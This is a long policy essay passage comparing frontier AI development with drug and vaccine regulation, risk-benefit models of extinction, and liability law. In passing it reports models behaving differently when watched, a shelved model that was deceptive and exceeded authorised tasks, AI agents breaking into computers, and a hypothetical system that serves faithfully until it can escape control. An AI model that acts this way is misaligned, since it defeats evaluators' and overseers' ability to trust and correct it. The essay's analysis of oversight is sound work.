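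Vaccine manufacturers gave up less. They pay the tax but can pass it on to buyers. They must keep and report safety records, with penalties for falsifying or destroying them, and they can no longer defeat a claim to the fund by proving they were careful. They are still liable for a badly made batch, and a company that withholds safety information from regulators can lose some of its protection.

Offit credits the scheme with saving vaccine manufacturing in the United States and wants to extend it to drugs. He isn't a neutral judge, since he co-invented a rotavirus vaccine that Merck sells, but the vaccine scheme itself seems reasonable because the government had already approved the vaccines and serious injuries were rare enough for a small tax on each dose to cover them.

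### RotaShield and the size of a trial

In August 1998, Wyeth introduced RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 unvaccinated ones developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides inside another. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

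By early July 1999, a national system for reporting suspected side effects had received 15 reports of the obstruction in vaccinated infants. On 16 July, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that doctors stop using RotaShield. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October, less than 14 months after it went on sale.

Later studies put the risk at about one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, more than a third of trials with 10,000 vaccinated infants would produce no extra cases. The companies that made the next two rotavirus vaccines therefore ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each.

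Few people think Wyeth did anything terrible. It had run trials, listed the obstruction as a possible side effect, and stopped selling the vaccine once the evidence showed that the vaccine caused it. Withdrawing the vaccine made sense for American infants but was probably bad for many infants elsewhere. Rotavirus was killing roughly one in 300 children in developing countries, more than 30 times the rate at which the vaccine caused obstructions, most of which were treatable where there were good hospitals. Most developing countries had to wait until at least 2006 for a replacement.

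### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in May 1999. Older drugs such as naproxen can cause dangerous stomach bleeding. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen. But 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, not that Vioxx had damaged it. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show which was true. In September 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, accused Merck of minimising the finding in its promotion of Vioxx. In 2004 a placebo-controlled trial found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Merck then took the drug off the market, after more than 80 million people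 had used it. An FDA scientist and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Merck paid $4.85 billion in 2007 to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault. Yet in 2005 the FDA's advisers had voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could go back on sale with strong warnings. People with severe arthritis and healthy hearts might well have chosen to take it. The complaint against Merck is therefore mainly that, for years after getting a worrying result, it preferred the more comfortable explanation and kept promoting the drug to people who could have chosen differently.

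An AI developer is more likely to end up in Merck's position than in Philip Morris's. It has a useful product, its own tests sometimes give alarming but ambiguous results, and it would lose a lot of money if it accepted the more serious explanation for them.

### Trials before release

These cases suggest several conditions that make a known medical risk acceptable. The manufacturer tests the product on a few people before selling it to many, someone outside the company approves it, and the people exposed are the ones who stand to benefit. Once the product is on sale, someone monitors it for harm, it can be withdrawn, and the people it injures receive compensation. A medicine can be acceptable without meeting every condition, as when a dying patient reasonably takes a drug that has hardly been tested in trials. But a product that met almost none of them would be hard to defend as a medicine.

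A new drug normally goes to a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands. AI developers also test their models before release and sometimes give a small group of customers early access, but no law defines the stages or what a model must do to pass each one.

Passing a test also means less for a model than for a vaccine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they recognise that someone is evaluating or overseeing them. Testing a vaccine for live poliovirus doesn't change whether the virus is present. For both models and vaccines, tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in every ten million tasks, a test of 50,000 tasks will almost certainly miss it, but a popular model might perform ten million tasks in a day.

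AI development also has a counterpart to Cutter's discarded batches. A developer can retrain a model that fails a safety test until it passes, and the final result alone would not show whether retraining had removed the fault or only taught the model to pass the test. An outside evaluator would need to see the failed results as well.

### The new outside evaluators

Outside testing expanded quickly in the autumn of 2026. In September, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work at Anthropic. The company argued that outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions, because it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety itself without helping criminals or competitors.

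The first results show both the value of this arrangement and its main weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The first Vioxx trial was so easy to argue about for the same reason.

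A committee of British MPs asked about the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide it and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Redaction alone is not damning. Drug regulators also read confidential material, and people accept this because the regulators can refuse to approve a drug based on what they read. METR can publish an unfavourable conclusion about Anthropic, but it can't refuse the company permission to do anything.

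OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, gave their own accounts of the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the details of the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
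|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably the monitoring of its models | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six-week pilot |
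| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions limit its conclusions.

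OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It is right about the standards, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily but still thinks it does not meet Altman's commitment.

The restrictions on talking to staff seem the most serious of these. Bernice Eddy's worry about the paralysed monkeys was not in the paperwork for the batches Cutter sold, and an evaluator who sees only the agreed files could easily miss a similar worry.

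The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But it also announced that it and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses use AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. That may produce good tests, but Accenture will have a large commercial interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. Drug companies pay for their own trials and for much of the FDA's work, so industry funding doesn't rule out credible testing. It is more worrying when the company can choose its evaluator and no regulator checks the evaluator's work.

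### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

A drug company can't legally sell a new medicine in the United States until it persuades the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. Regulators make mistakes, as they did with Cutter, but the company at least has to convince someone who won't profit from the sale.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, does not go this far. The companies agreed to use independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking into other people's, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

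In December officials set the end of the month as the deadline for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to hire outside auditors, with standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). A company that misses a deadline might be embarrassed, but the accord itself gives nobody the power to stop it from releasing a model.

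The auditors' task is also less demanding than the FDA's, because they are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Merck designed Vioxx to relieve pain without damaging the stomach. It did so, and an auditor who checked only that would have passed it.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer will hold a model back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the model, planned for release in October, after it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a major release despite fierce competition, so its internal tests evidently affect its release decisions.

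But OpenAI wrote the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the problem OpenAI had fixed. Drug companies abandon about nine in ten of the drugs they start testing on people, but they still need a regulator's approval to sell the rest.

Amodei agrees that companies should not make the final decision. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes requiring qualified third parties to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. In his November essay, he would let the government block training runs inside a company as well as releases, according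 to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) summary of the essay's proposals.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincerely worried but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. This is a good objection to the accord, but a weaker one to a law that would let a government agency stop Anthropic. But until the proposals become law, Anthropic decides whether its own models are safe enough.

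A developer isn't to blame for the absence of an AI regulator as it would be for evading one, and it can reasonably get credit for asking for one. But until one exists, the developer can't compare itself to a drug company without some substitute for regulatory approval. It could, for instance, promise not to release a model that an outside evaluator had rejected, and publish the promise so people would know if the developer broke it.

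### Monitoring, withdrawal and compensation

RotaShield's problem was discovered quickly because doctors and parents could report it directly to the government. AI incidents are harder for outsiders to recognise, so the public relies more on developers to report them. In October the White House task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A good reporting system would also accept reports from employees, customers and the owners of computers that a model had broken into.

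An AI model can be easier to withdraw than a medicine. Cutter had to recover bottles from doctors and pharmacies, whereas a company can take only minutes to switch off a model that runs solely on its own servers. The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government can also order a withdrawal. Switching off the servers doesn't withdraw a model whose files anyone can download or thieves have copied.

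No fund like the vaccine scheme exists for people harmed by AI. One funded by a small tax on AI use could plausibly work for ordinary damage, such as the cost of cleaning up after an AI agent breaks into a company's network. But the vaccine fund has paid out a little over $5 billion since 1988, a small fraction of the damage that Amodei fears from a swarm of agents, and no fund could compensate anyone for extinction.

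Amodei also doesn't ask for the protection that vaccine makers received. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks that following the rules should not shield AI companies from liability, and that regulation and lawsuits should work together. That seems right for now. Congress protected vaccine makers after regulators had approved their products and decades of use had shown roughly how often those products hurt people, and AI developers have not yet met those conditions.

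### Where the medical comparison fails

A drug trial protects the public by limiting the danger to a small group of volunteers. AI testing has already failed to do this. The break-ins by Claude models happened during security tests, before anyone had judged the tests dangerous to outsiders. The equivalent would be a drug trial that made people outside it ill. Approval before sale would therefore come too late for some AI dangers, which supports Amodei's proposal to let the government stop a training run.

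Biology also limits the harm a medicine can do. A contaminated dose of Cutter's vaccine could infect the child who received it and perhaps that child's family, and the outbreak faded by the summer because the supply of doses was finite. Vioxx hurt far more people, but one patient at a time, and the harm stopped growing once people stopped taking it. Investigators could find the cause while nearly everyone else was still safe. A flaw in an AI model, however, is present in every copy, and a model that can break into computers may be able to spread without anyone choosing to use it.

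Medicines and vaccines also differ from frontier AI because they mainly benefit the people who bear their risks. An infant who received RotaShield was exposed to a small danger and protected from a larger one, while many of the people exposed to a dangerous AI system will never have used it.

Nearly all of these differences make AI development harder to defend than medicine. The usual medical standard is lenient about uncertainty because doctors can start with a few patients and stop if something goes wrong. A developer that wants the same leniency needs to show that it can also limit early exposure and stop, which would mean testing its models where they can't reach the outside world, with evaluators who can see failures and stop the test.

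## How much risk large benefits could justify

Doctors accept a higher chance of killing a patient when the disease is worse. Some people defend the development of advanced AI in the same way, an argument that nobody could make for cigarettes. Nearly everyone alive will die of disease or old age. If AI could cure most diseases, slow ageing and make poor countries rich, a real chance of disaster might be worth taking. If development were delayed, some people would die of conditions that a faster programme would have cured in time.

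### The benefits AI developers expect

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Delay harms people like his father, who are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them in advance.

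Amodei expects machines to do much of the research. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He adds that AI may not advance nearly as quickly as he imagines.

The best evidence from 2026 is that AI development itself is speeding up, as METR found at Anthropic. Medicine may speed up less, because a new drug still needs years of human trials, however quickly it is designed.

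Many economists expect the wider benefits to come slowly. Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist, accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only a modest effect on total growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) attributes the delay to what he calls weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, so large gains must wait until machines can do nearly all of the slow steps. Weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one of them, such as the financial system.

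*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a forecast by Jones and Christopher Tonetti that output will be 4% higher by 2040, while AI researchers and executives expect large effects within decades or even years. The economists' forecast could be too low if AI takes over the slow steps sooner than they expect. Jones's earlier work shows that how much AI risk is worth accepting depends heavily on these forecasts.

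### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest model, people choose how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises their consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off.

People should stop using the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Here that ratio is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value is currently about 6. Because this is below 10, it makes sense to switch the AI on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should switch the AI off when the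 value reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

Here c is consumption, with today's American average set at 1. The curvature γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū is set so that life is better than death, which counts as zero. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and well-being can rise without limit. When γ is 2, it becomes 7 − 1/c, so well-being is 6 for the average American and stays below 7 however much a person consumes.

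The answer depends heavily on γ. With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches the stopping threshold of 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the threshold would fall to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the average American should never switch the AI on.

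Jones's second version is a single gamble. Either the AI kills everyone at once, or growth rises permanently from 2% a year to 10%. The AI might also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2, total welfare per person is

U = 7 ÷ (d + m) − 1 ÷ (d + m + g)

where m is the death rate, g is the growth rate and d is a discount of 1% a year on future well-being, after allowing for births. Without AI, U is 325. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which the gamble is worth exactly that much, or 1 − 325 ÷ U.

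| What AI brings if it goes well | Calculation | U | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% | 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 7/0.02 − 0 | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| Half the death rate, growth still 2% | 7/0.015 − 1/0.035 | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Half the death rate and growth of 10% | 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 | 458.0 | 29.0% |

Jones does not report the third case, but by the same formula, longer lives alone justify more than five times as much risk as rapid growth alone. More money can only raise a person from 6 towards 7, and ordinary growth would have provided part of that increase anyway. A lower death rate adds whole years at 6 or more, and it is in the same units as the danger because both concern the chance of dying.

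The cut-off still depends on curvature. With 10% growth and no medical gains, it is 35% when γ is close to 1 and only 1.9% when γ is 3. Halving the death rate raises these figures to 57% and 26.5%.

Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is therefore far too high to accept for economic growth alone, unless the benefit of extra wealth declines unusually slowly as people get richer. If AI only made everyone 4% richer at once, the formula with γ at 2 would give a cut-off of about 0.3%. A defence of accepting the risk Amodei estimates has to rest on medical advances beyond the cures people usually mention. Curing every cancer would add only a few years to life expectancy, so doubling it would require slowing ageing.

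### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to persuade people to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Yet in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that even a high risk may be worth accepting for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Instead of comparing its development to Russian roulette, as critics often do, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Humanity also faces deaths if it does not act, since about 170,000 people die every day.

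Bostrom's first calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This compares launching now only with never launching.

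When safety research can reduce the risk, waiting may be better. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk declines. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, within Amodei's range. If research halves it every year, r is 0.69, and the model recommends launching at a risk of 3.4%, after about 2.6 years. If research lowers the risk by only 1% of its value each year, the threshold is 69%, so the model recommends launching at once.

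The death rate in this formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A rate of 1/40 would mean about 200 million deaths next year, but the actual number is about 62 million, because most people are fairly young. With the actual rate, the recommended wait in the first case rises from 2.6 years to a little over four.

In later models, Bostrom adds discounting, better quality of life and risk aversion. He also assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study the system itself. The best strategy in these models is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work towards less careful developers, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A note on the version Bostrom posted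 online advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### Objections to the timing argument

Bostrom's paper counts only people alive now, and mostly the length and quality of their lives. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper accelerationist and complains that this restriction lets Bostrom disown its reckless conclusions by saying he was only exploring one point of view. That complaint is unfair, because the paper states its limits in its subtitle. Haggstrom is more convincing in arguing that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

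Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that existing people also want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, so a calculation that ignores these wishes doesn't describe those people's interests. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but, as one critic answered, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

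Others pointed out that the model leaves out some important possibilities. AI could produce outcomes worse than death, for instance if a few people used it to dominate everyone else permanently. Medical research could also lengthen lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify waiting longer.

As Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote, the arithmetic also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Hardly anyone would approve of a treatment that killed 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Jones's model also treats the two as equivalent, though Jones grants that people who think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths should accept less risk.

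### From larger benefits to permission

If the calculation favours building advanced AI, it still doesn't follow that a company may build it. In Bostrom's analogy, the same person bears the risk, receives the benefit and makes the decision. An AI developer is more like a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation, works out the odds alone, and operates on everyone in a town while they sleep. Even if the operation were a good bet for each of them, the surgeon would have wronged them by operating without their consent.

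Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A defender of AI could reply that nobody has asked the sick whether they consent to a delay. This reply has some force against a government that bans a promising treatment, but it is weaker as a defence of a company, because needing a cure does not usually entitle someone to endanger strangers to get it.

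The benefits may also not reach everyone who bears the risk. Jones's model gives everyone the average gain, but for someone who received neither the medicine nor the money, the highest acceptable risk would be zero. Jones notes that poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption, and should accept the 2% annual risk that the average American should refuse. Bostrom similarly thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner. Their reason to gamble disappears if they can't afford the treatments, and an AI company can't guarantee that they'll be able to.

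### What a delay costs

Most of the benefit of advanced AI would still arrive if developers built it later. A company that wants to justify going faster can therefore count only the benefit of having AI sooner.

Each year 62 million people die, about 0.8% of the world's population. Even if AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive than would die because of the wait, provided the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the delay is easily justified.

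*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. A developer could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow the original path of development. Because computing power keeps growing, that path would then take a smaller share of it, leaving the rest for more safety research. In one version, this cuts the risk to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

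That looks well worth doing, but it depends on how much protection each month of research provides, and Gan stresses that nobody knows. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases, the pause made people slightly worse off because it delayed growth and added little safety. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases were around 0.4%. These results make it hard to defend a pause during which nobody does useful safety work.

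A developer can also reduce risk by spending money. Jones (2025) starts *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* from the $10 million at which American agencies typically value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP each year on reducing the risk is usually justified, even if the welfare of future generations is ignored. A company that neglects cheap precautions can't use the benefits of its AI to justify the extra risk, because it could have provided nearly all of those benefits more safely.

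### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the births of all the people who might otherwise live later. If AI brings only wealth, giving these future lives full weight pushes the acceptable risk in Jones's model towards zero, even if the wealth is infinite.

If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, reducing the discount on the future raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%. Every later generation would live longer, so more people would be alive at any time.

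This second result appears to support a huge gamble on behalf of future generations only because it compares dangerous AI now with never getting the longer lives at all. If people could develop the same medicine safely in a hundred years, waiting would give up very little of a future that might last for millions, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction. Concern for future generations is therefore mostly a reason to wait, unless waiting would itself put humanity's survival at risk.

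### Claims made by the seller

Companies that would profit from AI also make many of the estimates of its benefits. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even larger risks. An executive who wins the race could also gain a fortune and a place in history. Haggstrom suspects that glory and ambition influence Amodei more than money does.

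The conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else check the estimates, particularly of how much would be lost by waiting. The benefits may still be real, and Amodei's warnings suggest that he cares about more than sales.

Tobacco and lead companies also pointed to benefits, which were partly real. Many smokers found cigarettes relaxing, though some of that was relief from a craving that earlier cigarettes had caused. Leaded gasoline made engines run better, though refiners had other ways to achieve that. A company that cites a benefit to justify a risk therefore needs to show that people could not get much the same benefit from something safer.

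For AI, the safer option might be a slower schedule, or a specialised system that designs drugs but can't break into computers. A developer that cites medicine as its reason for building a more general model should explain why a specialised one would not be enough. If it can't, the medical benefits don't justify the additional risk.

A sound claim should also be specific enough to be proven wrong. Amodei's prediction about curing diseases is, since it can be checked between 2031 and 2036, but that is too late to help anyone decide whether to train the next model. A developer could set earlier targets, such as the number of AI-designed treatments that pass late-stage trials by a given date, and let outsiders judge the results. It could also say in advance how much it would slow development if it missed those targets.

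## Harm that cannot be undone

Tobacco companies, like AI developers, risked irreversible harm, and smokers died of lung cancer. But the rest of society survived to hold the companies responsible. Lawyers read their files, courts ruled against them, and states collected money from them. An AI catastrophe could kill the people and destroy the institutions that do this work.

### What the older cases relied on

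People who judged older firms could assume there would be survivors, courts, evidence, compensation and a chance to regulate the next product. After the Cutter incident, Salk found the cause and a jury awarded damages. After RotaShield, manufacturers ran much larger trials of the vaccines that replaced it.

How much of this would remain after an AI disaster depends on the disaster.

| | AI agents wreck a company's network | An engineered pandemic kills a million people | People permanently lose control to AI | Extinction |
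|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working courts | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Usable evidence | Usually | Perhaps | Of little use | No |
| Full compensation | Usually | No | No | No |
| Chance to regulate the next product | Yes | Yes | No | No |

At $10 million per life, a pandemic that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, which no company could pay. Governments could still find out what went wrong and stop it from happening again. A permanent loss of control over AI would be closer to extinction in this respect, even if everyone survived, because people could no longer enforce a judgment or a new safety rule.

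Risking extinction is harder to defend than risking a wrecked network, because a company can pay for the network but can't compensate anyone for extinction. An AI developer that took this risk would therefore keep the profits if it succeeded and pay no compensation if it failed.

### Defendants who cannot pay

Liability makes companies careful because they expect to pay for the damage they do. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this incentive breaks down when the damage exceeds what they own. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they have. For the same reason, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

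Suppose the plant has a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 billion, and a $2 million safety system would cut that chance to 0.1%.

| | Everyone affected | The utility |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected loss without the system | $10 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss with the system | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| **Expected saving** | **$9 million** | **$0.9 million** |
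| Cost of the system | $2 million | $2 million |

The system is well worth its price to society, but not to the utility. If the utility has to pay for any accident it causes, it needs at least $222 million in assets before the system is worth buying. If it has to pay only when it was negligent, the threshold falls to $200 million, because buying the system would free it from liability. For this reason, Shavell finds that the problem is generally less severe under a negligence rule.

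Companies in this position also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

Shavell discusses several remedies. A government can make companies buy insurance, which works well if insurers can see how careful each company is. If they can't, an insured company may take even less care than before. A government can also demand a minimum level of assets, but this may shut out some small firms that ought to be allowed to operate (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*). Courts can extend liability to a parent company or shareholders, or send people to prison.

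None of these remedies works for extinction. An insurer would never have to pay out, so it has no reason to charge for the risk. No shareholders would be left to sue, and no judge would be left to sentence anyone. Executives have some reason to prevent extinction because they would die too, but their own deaths are a tiny part of the harm.

Shavell's remaining remedy is safety regulation, which applies before the accident, as does an injunction like the one four nonprofits requested in November 2026. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the danger that remains.

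### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He thinks courts could still deter such disasters by adding punitive damages when a smaller incident could have gone much worse.

In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil describes a company that has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million per life, the expected cost to everyone else is $80 billion, almost none of which appears in the company's accounts. The comparison is rough, since it applies an American value to every life and ignores what customers gain.

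Weil also imagines a system that does some ordinary damage but could have done far worse. The odds that it would kill a million people were one in 10,000, and the odds that it would wipe out humanity were one in a million. These risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths, which together come to $81 billion at the same value per life. Weil would recover this sum through the cases that reach court. If only one such system in ten caused an incident that led to a lawsuit, each award would have to be about $810 billion for companies to face the full expected cost.

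Awards of that size bring back Shavell's problem. Weil believes current insurance policies stop at about $10 billion, so most of an $810 billion award would go unpaid. Still, the threat of losing the whole company after a near miss deters much more than no threat.

He would combine these awards with compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it. A developer who dismisses the danger would therefore still need the agreement of a cautious outsider. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a February talk by Weil described a framework in which the required cover rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

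American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far these awards can exceed the victim's compensation. Weil would instead make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were careful.

One objection is that jurors can't estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil replies that they needn't be accurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. But Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment showed that people who know an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it was. Jurors in a near-miss case would probably set the damages too high, though this might partly make up for the share that companies can't pay.

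Readers of Weil's online summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, discussed the more troubling possibility that companies might learn to prevent the small incidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil accepts that this could happen. He proposes setting the highest damages where the precautions that would have prevented the small incident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

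The scheme also works only if near misses happen. In an essay for the magazine Noema, Weil contrasts an AI system that reveals its bad intentions early with one that serves its users faithfully until it can escape human control. A court could penalise the developer of the first system but would never hear a case about the second. Weil concedes that liability deters large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 suggest that at least some dangerous systems show warning signs.

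Weil (2024) wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's best argument is that regulators don't know how to make AI systems safe, so the law should give developers a reason to work it out. But his opponents seem to be right about extinction. Weil himself says that if a system causes extinction after appearing safe to everyone, no policy short of an outright ban would have helped.

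### Liability and record-keeping

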